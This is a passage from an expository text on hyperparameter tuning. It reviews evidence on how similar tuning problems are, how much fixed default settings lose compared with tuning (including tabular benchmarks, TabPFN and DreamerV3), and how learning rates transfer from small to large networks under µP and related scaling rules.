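Experience from earlier tasks helps only if tuning problems resemble one another. A tuner can exploit scores that form the same shape across tasks, such as a smooth rise to a single peak, even if the peak is in a different place each time. A shared default needs a closer resemblance, because the same settings have to score well on every task. Researchers have looked for both kinds of similarity, mostly by training a method at many settings and studying how the score varies.

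### Few hyperparameters matter

Suppose a tuner has nine trials for two hyperparameters, the learning rate and a penalty on large weights, but only the learning rate affects the score. A three-by-three grid tests three learning rates, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different rates. If the good rates form a single stretch that covers a fifth of the range and is equally likely to lie anywhere within it, random search has an 87 per cent chance of finding a good rate, compared with at most 75 per cent for three evenly spaced rates.

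*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared random search with earlier grid searches on small neural networks with seven hyperparameters. It used eight image datasets, five of them versions of the same handwritten digits. Eight random trials did as well as or better than grid searches that averaged 100 trials. This differs from what the no-free-lunch theorem implies for a set of problems closed under permutation, where the best of 100 distinct trials would beat the best of eight on average, wherever the tuner placed them.

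Bergstra and Bengio fitted a statistical model that estimates how quickly the score changes with each hyperparameter. Only one to four of the seven mattered much on any one dataset. The learning rate always did. The weight penalty was important for rotated digits, the number of units for one task about rectangles, and the schedule for lowering the learning rate for another. A grid with four values for each of these four hyperparameters alone would need 256 trials. The problems were therefore alike in having few important hyperparameters, but apart from the learning rate, the important ones differed between datasets.

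Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, found the same pattern in more modern networks. They trained a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier at 1,024 random settings each. Near the best setting, the error rises roughly as the square of the distance from it, plus random noise. Ignoring the noise, the share of random settings whose error is within a small gap g of the best is then proportional to

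g^(γ/2)

where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. If γ is 2, getting ten times closer to the best takes about ten times as many random trials. If γ is 7, it takes about 3,200 times as many. Three image networks of different generations, tuned over the same seven hyperparameters, all had an estimated γ of 2. Two text classifiers with five hyperparameters had a γ of 1. The simple formula described between 18 and 57 per cent of the random settings, depending on the network, so it is useful well beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the best one. But an equal γ does not imply that the best values are the same.

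### One peak or many

Tuning is much easier when the scores form a surface with a single peak, because a tuner that keeps moving uphill will reach it. Pushak and Hoos tested for a single peak in *AutoML Loss Landscapes* (2022), using several methods, including neural networks and XGBoost. They put a margin of error around each score and checked whether any single-peaked surface would fit within all the margins.

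Pushak and Hoos first varied one hyperparameter at a time, with the others fixed at their best values. Of 45 such slices, 44 were consistent with a single peak. The exception arose because four of the five training runs at one XGBoost setting had exceeded a time limit, and the dip disappeared when Pushak and Hoos repeated the runs. The complete surfaces, with all hyperparameters varying, were also single-peaked or very close to it. A crude tuner that adjusted each hyperparameter once, in random order, found a setting statistically tied with the best on every problem.

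Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the grid had only three values for ten of XGBoost's eleven hyperparameters, and three different scores in random order form a single peak two times in three. A single peak in a longer row of scores is stronger evidence. Of the n! ways to arrange n different scores in a row, only 2ⁿ⁻¹ have a single peak, which is 16 out of 120 for five learning rates and about one in 7,000 for ten. A set of problems that nearly all have one peak is therefore very far from closed under permutation.

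*On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (Huang and Li, 2023) is a much larger study, covering over 1,500 surfaces from 63 datasets and more than 11 million evaluated settings. Most surfaces were fairly smooth and flattened out near the top. Some had several peaks, up to dozens for decision trees, but the lesser peaks were usually small, so an uphill search would seldom get stuck on one. Surfaces for choosing a network's layout had considerably more peaks.

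A more recent study gives a rougher picture. Dick and Lonsway (2026), in *ExaTune*, evaluated all 285,080 settings on eight grids. In the table, "slope" is the correlation between a setting's score and its closeness to the best setting, and "peaks" is the share of settings that outscore all their neighbours:

| Method and dataset | Settings | Slope | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, digits | 1,000 | 0.62 | – |
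| Random forest, incomes | 70,200 | 0.40 | 2.4% |
| Nearest neighbours, wine | 32,040 | 0.23 | 35.3% |
| Gradient boosting, housing | 51,480 | 0.19 | 0.3% |
| XGBoost, gestational diabetes | 4,862 | 0.11 | 10.5% |
| Ridge regression, diabetes | 8,316 | 0.02 | 0.7% |
| XGBoost, *Titanic* passengers | 112,320 | −0.01 | 5.2% |
| XGBoost, maternal risk | 4,862 | −0.12 | 29.3% |

Differences in how the researchers counted may explain much of the apparent conflict between these hundreds or thousands of peaks and the earlier findings. Dick and Lonsway count a setting as a peak if it beats its neighbours by any margin, while Pushak and Hoos ignore bumps within the margin of error. Pushak and Hoos also found low values for the slope measure on the problems their crude tuner solved, so a value near zero does not mean that a problem is hard.

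Dick and Lonsway report that tuners with 100 trials came very close to the best score. Averaged over seven of the surfaces, random search fell short by 0.0022 and the best tuners by 0.0011. These figures are hard to reconcile with their finding that fewer than one setting in a thousand scored within 0.05 of the best on the gestational diabetes data. A hundred random trials would usually miss all of those settings, which alone would push random search's average shortfall above 0.006.

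### A reported violation of the theorem

Measuring how far real problems depart from closure would matter less if search methods could differ even on a closed set. Sroka reported such differences in March 2026, after adding and subtracting the 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four points. Across the original functions, each of the 24 search orders needed 30 trials in total to find a 0 (or try all four points if there was none), as the theorem requires. Average performance on the recombined sets differed significantly from the original (F = 110.68, the ratio of variation between sets to variation within them).

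This F value compares sets of functions, whereas the theorem compares search methods on the same set. The recombined functions are also not new. In one of Sroka's examples, 0010 and 1001 add up to 1011, which is among the original 16. Trying the first, third, fourth and second points in that order takes four trials to find the 0 in 1011. Sroka counts only three, by adding the one trial needed on 0010 to the two needed on 1001. The apparent violation therefore seems to come from adding up trial counts rather than from searching the combined function.

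Sroka also sampled functions on 10 to 100 points. At ten points, the best and worst search orders differed by more than 18 per cent on functions with about as many 0s as 1s. The full set of such functions is closed under permutation, so all orders perform equally well on average across it, and the gap must come from the choice of sample. The sample contained about 17 such functions at ten points and only one at 100. None of the functions came from a tuning problem, so the study provides no evidence about how alike real tuning problems are.

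### Rough edges, noise and reinforcement learning

Performance can stop varying smoothly with the hyperparameters near the settings where training starts to fail. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein reported in 2024 that the boundary between settings at which a neural network trains and settings at which it does not is intricate and fractal-like. Near this boundary, a tiny change in the learning rate can turn success into failure or back again, so a trial there is a poor guide to neighbouring settings. This is compatible with the smooth surface that Lourie and colleagues found, because they were looking at the region around the best settings. The boundary would be a serious problem for tuning only if the best settings lay very close to it.

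Random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, affect every score. Lourie and colleagues trained their image network 128 times at each of eight settings, ranging from good to bad. Among the better settings, the error rate had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points. If two of these settings truly differ by 0.1 points, a single run of each will rank them wrongly more than a quarter of the time. The worst settings varied more. This noise creates false peaks and makes the rankings on two datasets look less alike than they are.

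Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, is probably an exception to this similarity. One of its hyperparameters, the discount factor, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Suppose a program can take a reward of 1 now or wait 50 steps for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.05, so the program takes the 1. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth about 6, so the program waits. When all rewards arrive within a few steps, the lower factor loses little and often makes learning steadier, because the program has less of the future to predict. The better value therefore depends on the environment. None of the studies of tuning surfaces described above covers reinforcement learning, so they don't show that its tuning problems are alike.

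### Do the same settings win?

Two tasks can each have a single smooth peak in score and still have completely different good settings. If the score rises steadily with the learning rate on one task and falls steadily on the other, the best rate for the first is the worst for the second.

Huang and Li ranked the same settings of a method on different datasets and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The median was above 0.65. For two problems drawn independently from a set closed under permutation, with all functions equally likely, the average correlation would be zero, because every rearrangement of the second problem's scores is equally likely. Unlike problems drawn this way, these tuning problems tended to favor the same settings, which is necessary for a shared default to work well.

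Part of the correlation may come from settings that do badly everywhere, so agreement among the best settings is more relevant to choosing a default. Huang and Li compared the top tenth of settings on pairs of datasets. The median number of settings in both groups was around 40 per cent of the number in at least one. A top-tenth setting on one dataset therefore had about a 57 per cent probability of being in the top tenth on the other, compared with 10 per cent by chance. A reused setting that misses the top tenth may still perform nearly as well, since the surfaces tend to be flat near the top.

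Changing the dataset altered the rankings more than shrinking it did. When Huang and Li trained on only a tenth of the same dataset, the median correlation with the full-data ranking was above 0.85 in most cases. Between some pairs of datasets, the rankings were almost unrelated. The largest differences Huang and Li describe came from two tasks in biomechanics and computational physics, where the surfaces for a standard collection of network designs looked very different from those for ordinary image recognition.

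### A sample that researchers did not pick

Researchers chose all of these datasets, often because they were convenient or already popular. Of Huang and Li's 63 datasets, 57 come from a single benchmark of tabular data. The range of settings researchers choose also affects how similar the problems look. Huang and Li left out hyperparameters with no obvious effect and concentrated on promising regions. A wider range would probably include more settings that fail on every dataset, and so raise the correlation between rankings without making it easier to choose a good default.

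A better test would use the tuning jobs that people actually run. A company that offers tuning as a service could draw 400 jobs at random from its records, all using the same learning method, and run the same list of settings on each with several random seeds. For each setting, it could calculate the share of jobs on which that setting came within one percentage point of the best score found. With 400 jobs, the margin of error for each share would be at most about five points. If some setting came that close to the best score on 90 per cent of jobs, it would be a good default for that company's customers. If no setting did so on more than 30 per cent, but nearly every job had a single smooth peak, most customers would do better with a tuner than with a default. A separate sample of reinforcement-learning jobs would show whether that field is an exception.

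## How much does one fixed setting lose?

The best setting varies from task to task, so a shared default performs worse than the best setting on almost every task. Few people would do hundreds of training runs to recover a tenth of a percentage point, but many would to recover ten points. Researchers have measured this loss in performance for several kinds of learning method, and it varies widely.

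### Tunability

Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, gave the loss a name and a definition. Let R_j(θ) be the expected error of a learning method with setting θ on dataset j. Let θ* be the best common default, meaning the one setting with the lowest average error over all the datasets, and let θ_j* be the best setting for dataset j alone. The *tunability* of the method on dataset j is

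d_j = R_j(θ*) − R_j(θ_j*)

and its overall tunability is the average of d_j over the datasets. In the earlier example with two equally common kinds of problem, tunability is 0.10, because the best default averages 0.75 and choosing a setting for each kind averages 0.85.

Probst and colleagues measured tunability for six methods on 38 datasets with two classes each. A program picked datasets and settings at random and recorded the scores, about half a million of them for most of the methods. From these records they fitted a statistical model for each dataset that predicts the score of any setting. They then searched 100,000 random settings for the best common default, and did the same for the best setting on each dataset. The score was the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The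 table shows how far each default fell short of the best setting, on average:

| Method | Software default | Best common default | Common default, on datasets not used to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (a penalised linear method) | 0.069 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Decision tree | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.031 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Support vector machine | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
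| Random forest | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| XGBoost | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.017 |

With XGBoost's default settings in 2018, the average loss in AUC compared with perfect tuning was 0.043, and the best common default cut this to 0.014. The second figure understates the loss, because Probst and colleagues measured it on the same 38 datasets they used to choose the new default. They therefore also chose defaults on nine tenths of the datasets and tested them on the rest, and the loss rose to 0.017. A better default thus recovered 0.026 of the 0.043, or 60 per cent of what perfect tuning would have gained, but it used 4,168 rounds of training instead of 500.

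For the support vector machine, a better default recovered only 14 per cent. This may be partly because the software's default already used a formula to set one hyperparameter, 1 divided by the number of features, and Probst and colleagues could replace it only with a constant. They suggest that defaults that depend on the dataset might do considerably better than theirs.

The figure for nearest neighbours is also uncertain, because the best common default was 30 neighbours, the highest number the search allowed. A larger number might have been better.

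A few losses are also far larger than the averages. On one dataset, elastic net's best common default lost 0.5, the difference between guessing and a perfect ranking. Without that dataset, the method's average loss would fall from 0.024 to about 0.011.

All these losses are relative to the best setting in the whole search space. A tuner with a limited budget would usually gain less.

### A short list of defaults

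If no single default is good enough, a software maker can supply several. In *Learning Multiple Defaults for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), Pfisterer, van Rijn and colleagues learned ordered lists of settings from earlier results. On a new dataset, the user cross-validates the settings on the list and keeps the best. This amounts to tuning with trials that are all fixed in advance and, unlike those of a warm start, are the same for every dataset.

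The settings on a good list make up for one another's weaknesses. Suppose three settings have these scores on three earlier datasets:

| Setting | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 60 | 85 |
| B | 88 | 84 | 62 | 84 |
| C | 60 | 62 | 90 | 62 |

1. Setting A has the highest median, so it goes first on the list.
2. A user who tries A and then B keeps the better score on each dataset, which gives 90, 85 and 62, with a median of 85.
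3. A user who tries A and then C gets 90, 85 and 90, with a median of 90. Setting C therefore goes second, although it is the worst of the three on its own.

Pfisterer and colleagues applied this greedy procedure to real results, after rescaling the scores so that every dataset had the same average and spread. The procedure doesn't always find the best possible list, but finding that list is computationally very hard. There are about 370 billion ways to choose just six settings out of 256. In a test with lists of up to six settings, the greedy lists did about as well on new datasets as the exact solutions.

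The main experiment covered six learning methods, three of them on 38 datasets and three on up to 100. The researchers left out one dataset at a time, learned a list of settings from the others and tested the list on the omitted dataset. The lists usually ranked above random search even when random search had two to four times as many trials, and lists of four settings clearly beat random search for decision trees and elastic net. For random forests the advantage was often negligible, as expected, because they gain so little from tuning.

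Pfisterer and colleagues conclude that the lists "consistently outperform the other strategies", but this overstates their advantage over Bayesian optimisation, which was often among the highest-ranked strategies when given 32 trials. The evidence better supports the claim that four to eight well-chosen defaults came close to Bayesian optimisation's performance with a fraction of the computation. Longer lists brought smaller gains, partly because the later settings increasingly suit individual past datasets.

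### Tuned and default scores on tables

The most extensive current evidence comes from tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a feature. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51. They rejected the rest for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or the lack of a real prediction task. For most methods, they ran one default setting and 200 random ones, then picked the best by cross-validation.

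TabArena ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A method with a 400-point lead over another should win about ten of every eleven comparisons between them. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. TabArena also reports each method's *improvability*, the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's error, averaged over datasets.

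One of the methods, RealMLP, is a neural network designed to work well without tuning. David Holzmüller, Léo Grinsztajn and Ingo Steinwart introduced it in *Better by Default* (2024). They tuned its default on 118 datasets and tested it on 90 others. The next table uses the ratings in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), which dates from September. The last two columns are calculations from those ratings and from the improvability figures:

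| Method | Default rating | Tuned rating | Expected wins for the tuned version over the default | Rough cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1217 | 1401 | 74% | 5% |
| LightGBM | 1178 | 1362 | 74% | 4% |
| XGBoost | 1203 | 1329 | 67% | 3% |
| CatBoost | 1355 | 1382 | 54% | 1% |

The last column is calculated from the improvability figures. For example, LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another as XGBoost and CatBoost do, has an improvability of 20.6 per cent with the default and 17.1 per cent after tuning. The best method's error is therefore about 79.4 per cent of LightGBM's default error and 82.9 per cent of its tuned error, so the tuned error is about 96 per cent of the default one (79.4 / 82.9). The conversion is rough because the figures are averages over datasets.

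Tuning beats the default on most datasets but lowers the error by only a few per cent. It also takes far more computing time. LightGBM took 2 seconds per thousand rows of data with its default and 417 seconds with tuning. A 4 per cent lower error may well be worth 200 times the computation for a bank that scores millions of loans, but probably isn't for a quick analysis.

RealMLP gains as much from further tuning as LightGBM does, even though its default was carefully tuned. That default is still good by the standards of neural networks. In Erickson and colleagues' original results, it had a rating of 1246, while two older neural networks reached only 1159 and 1223 after tuning. Some of that lead comes from RealMLP's design rather than its default setting.

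The choice of method can also matter as much as tuning. With default settings, CatBoost scores 1355, slightly ahead of tuned XGBoost and almost level with tuned LightGBM.

TabArena tunes only by random search, so a better tuner might widen the gaps somewhat. Holzmüller and developers of some of the other methods are among its co-authors, as the paper discloses.

### A prior made of artificial tables

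TabPFN goes further and removes the training step for each new dataset. Its developers at Prior Labs wrote a program that generates artificial tables, each with its own randomly chosen relationships between columns. They trained a neural network on these tables to predict hidden labels from the labelled rows. To use it on a real table, a user gives the network the labelled rows and the rows to be predicted, and it returns predictions without changing its weights. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the original version showed that a single pass through a network trained this way could approximate Bayesian inference, which combines a prior with the data.

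This comes close to what Wolpert asked for, which was to specify a prior over problems and then find the method that does best under it. Here the prior is the program that generates the tables, and the long training run finds the method. Whether real tables resemble the artificial ones is an empirical question.

On TabArena they evidently do. TabPFN-3.5 has a rating of 1866 with no tuning. RealMLP, the best conventional method, reaches 1474 even when it combines the predictions of several tuned settings. With that gap, TabPFN-3.5 should win about nine out of ten comparisons between the two. It also rates higher than AutoGluon (1786), which spends four hours fitting and combining many models.

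TabArena includes only datasets for which a random split into training and test rows is appropriate. Random splits don't suit many real tasks. A hospital may want predictions from a model trained only on other hospitals' patients, and a bank needs to predict next month's fraud from last month's. For *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) collected 142 datasets that include such tasks, which they call grouped and temporal. Three pre-trained models, one of them an earlier version of TabPFN, did best on small tables and on those with random splits, but they could not compete with conventional methods on grouped data or on tables with more than 100,000 rows.

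Prior Labs responded by changing the prior, so the program behind TabPFN-3.5 generates more tables with grouped data, very many columns, or columns with very many categories. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on the same benchmark. Tuned and combined neural networks still do better on the benchmark's grouped, temporal and large datasets, although TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on grouped and temporal tables with up to 100,000 rows.

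These results support two of the rival views. Real tables share enough structure for one untuned method to beat tuned rivals on most of them. But the exceptions follow a predictable pattern, and the developers improved the method by identifying a missing assumption. Because the benchmark helped reveal that omission, it is now a weaker test of how the method would do on a kind of table nobody has anticipated.

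### Training neural networks

Several research groups have designed training methods for neural networks that set the learning rate automatically. Most start from a result about a simple class of error functions. If D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, G is the steepest slope and K is the number of steps, the ideal constant learning rate is

D / (G√K)

Nobody knows D in advance. A method called Prodigy estimates it during training from the progress so far. Another method, Mechanic, adjusts the overall size of an ordinary training algorithm's steps.

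Kasimbeg and colleagues tested learning-rate-free methods on AlgoPerf, a benchmark with eight tasks, including speech recognition, translation and the reconstruction of medical scans. Each task has a target score and a time limit. With the defaults from their authors' code, only one of the methods reached a target, and it did so on only one task. On translation, where scores run from 0 to 100, Prodigy, one of these methods, scored 0.57. NadamW, a standard algorithm, scored 30.07 with a single setting used on all eight tasks.

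The researchers then looked for better defaults. For each method they drew 200 random settings and trained all eight tasks with each one. They retrained the three best settings five times with different random seeds, and kept the winner. They repeated the procedure with different lengths of training, and gave NadamW and AdamW, two versions of the usual algorithm for training neural networks, the same number of trials. The benchmark score rewards both reaching targets and reaching them quickly:

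| Method, with one setting for all tasks | Targets reached, out of 8 | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 4 | 0.498 |
| NadamW | 5 | 0.480 |
| Prodigy | 5 | 0.477 |
| Mechanic | 4 | 0.469 |

Prodigy's translation score rose to 28.81, partly because the new settings included a schedule that lowers the learning rate towards the end of training. The original defaults were therefore much worse than they had to be. But removing the need to choose a learning rate had no clear advantage over finding one good learning rate for all eight tasks.

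In the detailed results for NadamW, the nine settings that reached the final round met all eight targets between them, but no single setting met more than five. The winner missed the target for medical scans, with 0.723 instead of 0.724, and the one for translation by less than a point. It fell further short on predicting the properties of molecules, with 0.253 instead of 0.281. With so many attempts, some of the nine probably met a target by luck, so the difference of three targets likely overstates what choosing a setting for each task would gain.

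These settings also differed slightly between tasks, because the schedule depends on the planned length of training, which was a fixed share of a limit that ranged from about 32,000 to 560,000 steps. Schedule-Free Adam, a later method that doesn't use the schedule, reached seven of the eight targets in a rough comparison. The schedule may therefore have made a good common setting as hard to find as the learning rate did.

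### Reinforcement learning

One fixed setting can work well even in reinforcement learning, which looked like the field where it would lose most because the best discount factor depends on how long rewards take to arrive. The main evidence is DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025). The program learns to predict the results of possible actions and trains on its own predictions. With one configuration, it did better than specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, from video games to simulated robot control. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

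Much of the design makes different tasks more alike for the learning method. For example, one game may give a reward of 1 point for a success and another 1,000, and a learning rate that suits the first could be far too high for the second. DreamerV3 replaces a positive number x with ln(x + 1), so 1 becomes 0.69 and 1,000 becomes 6.9, which reduces a thousandfold difference to a tenfold one. The program also divides its estimates of total future reward by their typical spread.

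In the earlier one-weight model, dividing the error 4(w − t)² by 4 would likewise give (w − t)², so one learning rate would suit both problems.

DreamerV3 uses a single discount factor of about 0.997. At that setting, the reward of 10 after 50 steps in the earlier example is worth 8.6, so the program would wait for it. A discount factor this high can also work for tasks with quick rewards, as long as the method can make the harder predictions it requires.

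DreamerV3's "configuration" does not include the size of the network or the amount of training per step of experience, which both differed between groups of tasks. Hafner and colleagues also compared DreamerV3 mainly with other methods, not with versions of DreamerV3 tuned for each task. The results are strong evidence that one setting can be good on a wide range of tasks, but they do not measure how much DreamerV3 would gain from such tuning.

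### Judging a claim that a method needs no tuning

Someone has usually tuned a fixed setting already. A search like the one on AlgoPerf takes 1,600 training runs for each method and each length of training, before the final round begins. That much computation is reasonable for a default that thousands of people will use, and it doesn't count against the result. But users need to know which tasks the designers tuned on, because those tasks define the kind of problem the setting is for. If the designers adjusted a setting by hand and kept no record, nobody can tell which tasks they used.

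The measured loss also depends on whether the designers tested the setting on tasks they hadn't used to choose it. For elastic net, Probst and colleagues found an average loss of 0.024 on the datasets they had used and 0.037 on others, so the first figure understated the loss on new datasets by about a third. Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge that they had no held-out tasks, so their settings would probably score somewhat worse elsewhere. Even held-out tasks are a mild test if they come from the same collection as the tasks used to choose the setting. *Beyond IID* gave TabPFN a harder test because many of its datasets were of a different kind.

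A claim of superiority depends just as much on how well the rivals were tuned. On the TabArena ratings, CatBoost's default should beat LightGBM's default 73 per cent of the time, but tuned LightGBM only 49 per cent of the time. Either comparison can be fair, depending on the claim. To show that a default is the best one available, researchers should compare it with other good defaults, but to show that tuning is unnecessary, they have to compare it with a tuned version of the same method. Kasimbeg and colleagues warn against comparing a new method with an old one left at its library defaults, since those may be needlessly poor.

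Averages and ratings are a poor guide to the worst case. A default that loses 0.01 on 37 datasets and 0.5 on one has an average loss of 0.023, the same as a default that loses 0.023 on all 38. Most users would much prefer the second. But a complete failure is easy to notice. Anyone who saw a translation score of 0.57 would know something was wrong and try another setting. A loss of a few points is more likely to go unnoticed, because the only way to discover it is to tune.

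### What would settle the dispute

People who disagree about fixed settings often have different tasks in mind, so experiments could settle the matter only one field at a time. The designers of a method would first publish their default and describe the tasks it is for. Other people would then collect new tasks that fit the description and run both the default and a tuner that starts from it, giving the tuner budgets of perhaps 5, 50 and 500 trials. They would report the loss on every task, measured on data that the tuner had not used.

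The number of tasks can be modest. Suppose both sides agree beforehand to count any loss above one percentage point as a failure. If the default has no failures on 60 randomly chosen tasks, its true failure rate is very probably below 5 per cent, because a default that failed on 5 per cent of tasks would get through all 60 less than one time in twenty. Practitioners in that field could then reasonably stop tuning.

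If there were many failures, the next step would be to check whether anyone could have predicted them from a description of the task. If so, as with grouped tables, the people who ask for stated assumptions would be right, since a clearer statement of the default's limits would have warned its users. If the failures were unpredictable but a search of five trials recovered most of the lost performance, a short list of defaults would be better than any single one. The worst result would be failures that nobody could predict and that took hundreds of trials to fix, because each task in that field would then need its own tuning.

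## Do settings found on small models hold for large ones?

Developers of a large language model may be able to afford only one full training run, so they tune a small model and carry its settings over. To adjust for the difference in size, they can work out from the network's structure how each hyperparameter should change as the network grows, or they can train many small models, fit a formula to their best settings and extrapolate to the large model.

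### Why the best learning rate moves

A network's width is the number of units in each layer. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights and adds up the results. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Both move every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient.

Suppose a unit's inputs are each 1 or −1 and the learning rate is 0.001. Each weight moves in a direction that depends on its input, so the effects tend to add up instead of cancelling. With 256 inputs, one step can change the unit's total by 256 × 0.001, or about 0.26. With 4,096 inputs, it can change the total by about 4.1, which may make training unstable. Ordinary scaling gives wider networks smaller starting weights but does not correct for this growth in the updates.

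Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, measured how the best learning rate changed with width in a small image-recognition network trained with plain gradient descent. As the width grew from 256 to 8,192, the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest network gave very bad results or failed to train.

### The maximal update parametrisation

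Their remedy is the maximal update parametrisation, or µP. It chooses starting weights and learning rates layer by layer, so that each step changes every layer's outputs by about the same amount at any width. For hidden-layer weights under Adam, the rule is

η(n) = η(n₀) × n₀ / n

where η is the learning rate, n₀ the width of the small network and n the width of the large one. Going from width 256 to width 4,096 multiplies the width by 16, so a rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0000625. One step then changes the unit's total by 4,096 × 0.0000625, or about 0.26 again.

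Other layers need different rules. The embedding layer's learning rate stays the same because the layer looks up a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) and does not sum across the width. The output layer's rate is divided by 16, and the variance of its starting weights is divided by 256 instead of the usual 16. Dividing every rate by 16 would make the embedding layer of a wide network learn very slowly.

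On a German–English translation task, Yang and colleagues tuned a network a quarter as wide as the target network. For the same computation, they could try 64 settings on the small network or five on the full-sized one. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 when they used µP to transfer settings from the small network, and 35.00 when they tuned the full-sized network directly. When they copied settings without µP, training failed.

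The largest test in "Tensor Programs V" used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The settings were tuned on a model of width 256, with about 40 million weights, and transferred to the large model, which had width 4,096. Tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the full training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. But the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, and lower numerical precision. The comparison therefore shows that the transferred settings worked well, but not how much of the improvement came from them.

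Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, ran a cleaner test on much smaller networks. They tried 720 settings at width 48, transferred the best one to widths of up to 384, and compared it with a grid of 216 settings at each new width. With µP, the transferred setting was consistently close to the best in the grid, while the unchanged setting did worse as the networks grew. But the largest network had only 3.5 million weights, and the comparison grids included only four learning rates.

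### When transfer is worth having

Tuning on a small model is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a smaller width than the loss does. Otherwise, a model wide enough to give the right learning rate would already perform about as well as the large one, and nobody would need to train the large one. Yang and colleagues found widths in practice at which the learning rate had settled but the loss had not, though they called the existence of such widths a theoretical puzzle.

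*Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) stresses that the best learning rate must converge quickly relative to performance as width grows, not merely converge. Near the best rate, the extra loss grows as the square of the error in the rate's logarithm. If that error shrinks with width n as n^(−β), the extra loss shrinks as n^(−2β). Suppose the gain still available from a wider model shrinks as n^(−α), with α and β both 1/2. Making the small model 16 times as wide then cuts the extra loss by a factor of 16 but the remaining gain by a factor of only 4. Soufiane Hayou proved in 2026 that the best rate converges under µP, but only for deep linear networks trained on all the data at every step.

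### Weight decay and the faulty assumption

AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate η times a coefficient λ. Over time this shrinkage balances the growth from updates. The size of an update relative to the weights is then proportional to √(ηλ). If µP divides η by 16 and λ stays the same, relative updates become a quarter as large.

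µP makes relative updates smaller in wider networks because it assumes that updates keep lining up with a layer's inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that in language models they do so only briefly, at the start of training. For the rest of training, equal relative updates had about equal effects at different widths, so the smaller updates slowed the wide network's learning. One cause is batch size, the amount of data in each training step. A batch contained about a million tokens and the layers had only a few thousand inputs, so the effects of different tokens interfered with one another.

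The solution is to multiply the weight decay λ by 16 when dividing the learning rate η by 16, which keeps their product constant. In a test on a model with a billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens, learning rates transferred well with this change and poorly without it. Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP's main practical benefit is to keep early updates small, as a longer warm-up would. When they replaced µP with an extra warm-up that raised the learning rate exponentially, transfer was sometimes as good. However, the warm-up could need tuning, and training was less stable at high learning rates.

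The small-network test by Mallik and colleagues cannot help with this question, because weight decay had almost no effect on their results.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) examines which parts of µP are necessary. It identifies four differences between µP and ordinary scaling and compares language models trained with all 16 combinations, at widths from 128 to 2,048. Giving the embedding layer its µP learning rate was enough to make ordinary scaling transfer about as well as µP. The paper's version of ordinary scaling already divided every learning rate by the width, so the result suggests that practitioners need that rule, an exception for the embedding layer, and little else.

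Most of these runs used a fixed number of training steps. When Kalra and Barkeshli increased the data in proportion to model size, as developers often do, stronger weight decay made transfer less robust. They had kept ηλ, the product of learning rate and weight decay, constant and concluded that this rule is inadequate when training also gets longer. They ran each configuration only once.

### Depth, batch size and longer training

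Yang and colleagues had reported from small experiments that settings also transfer across batch size and training time. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, found that learning rates did not transfer across either without adjustment. Their rule multiplies both the learning rate and the weight decay by

√(batch size ratio / data ratio)

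When the training data grows fourfold and the batch size stays the same, the method therefore halves both. If the batch size also grows fourfold, neither changes. For deeper networks, the method scales down what each layer adds to the running result.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues at Apple tuned a model with 50 million weights on 1.6 billion tokens, then transferred the settings to a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 26 billion tokens, which took about 420 times the computation. They also tuned hyperparameters separately for 13 types of component. At the small scale, a model with one shared value for each hyperparameter had to train 2.3 times as long to match the separately tuned one. At the large scale, it had to train only about 1.3 times as long. The researchers do not know whether the transfer was imperfect or separate tuning simply matters less in large models. They used one dataset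 and one type of learning-rate schedule.

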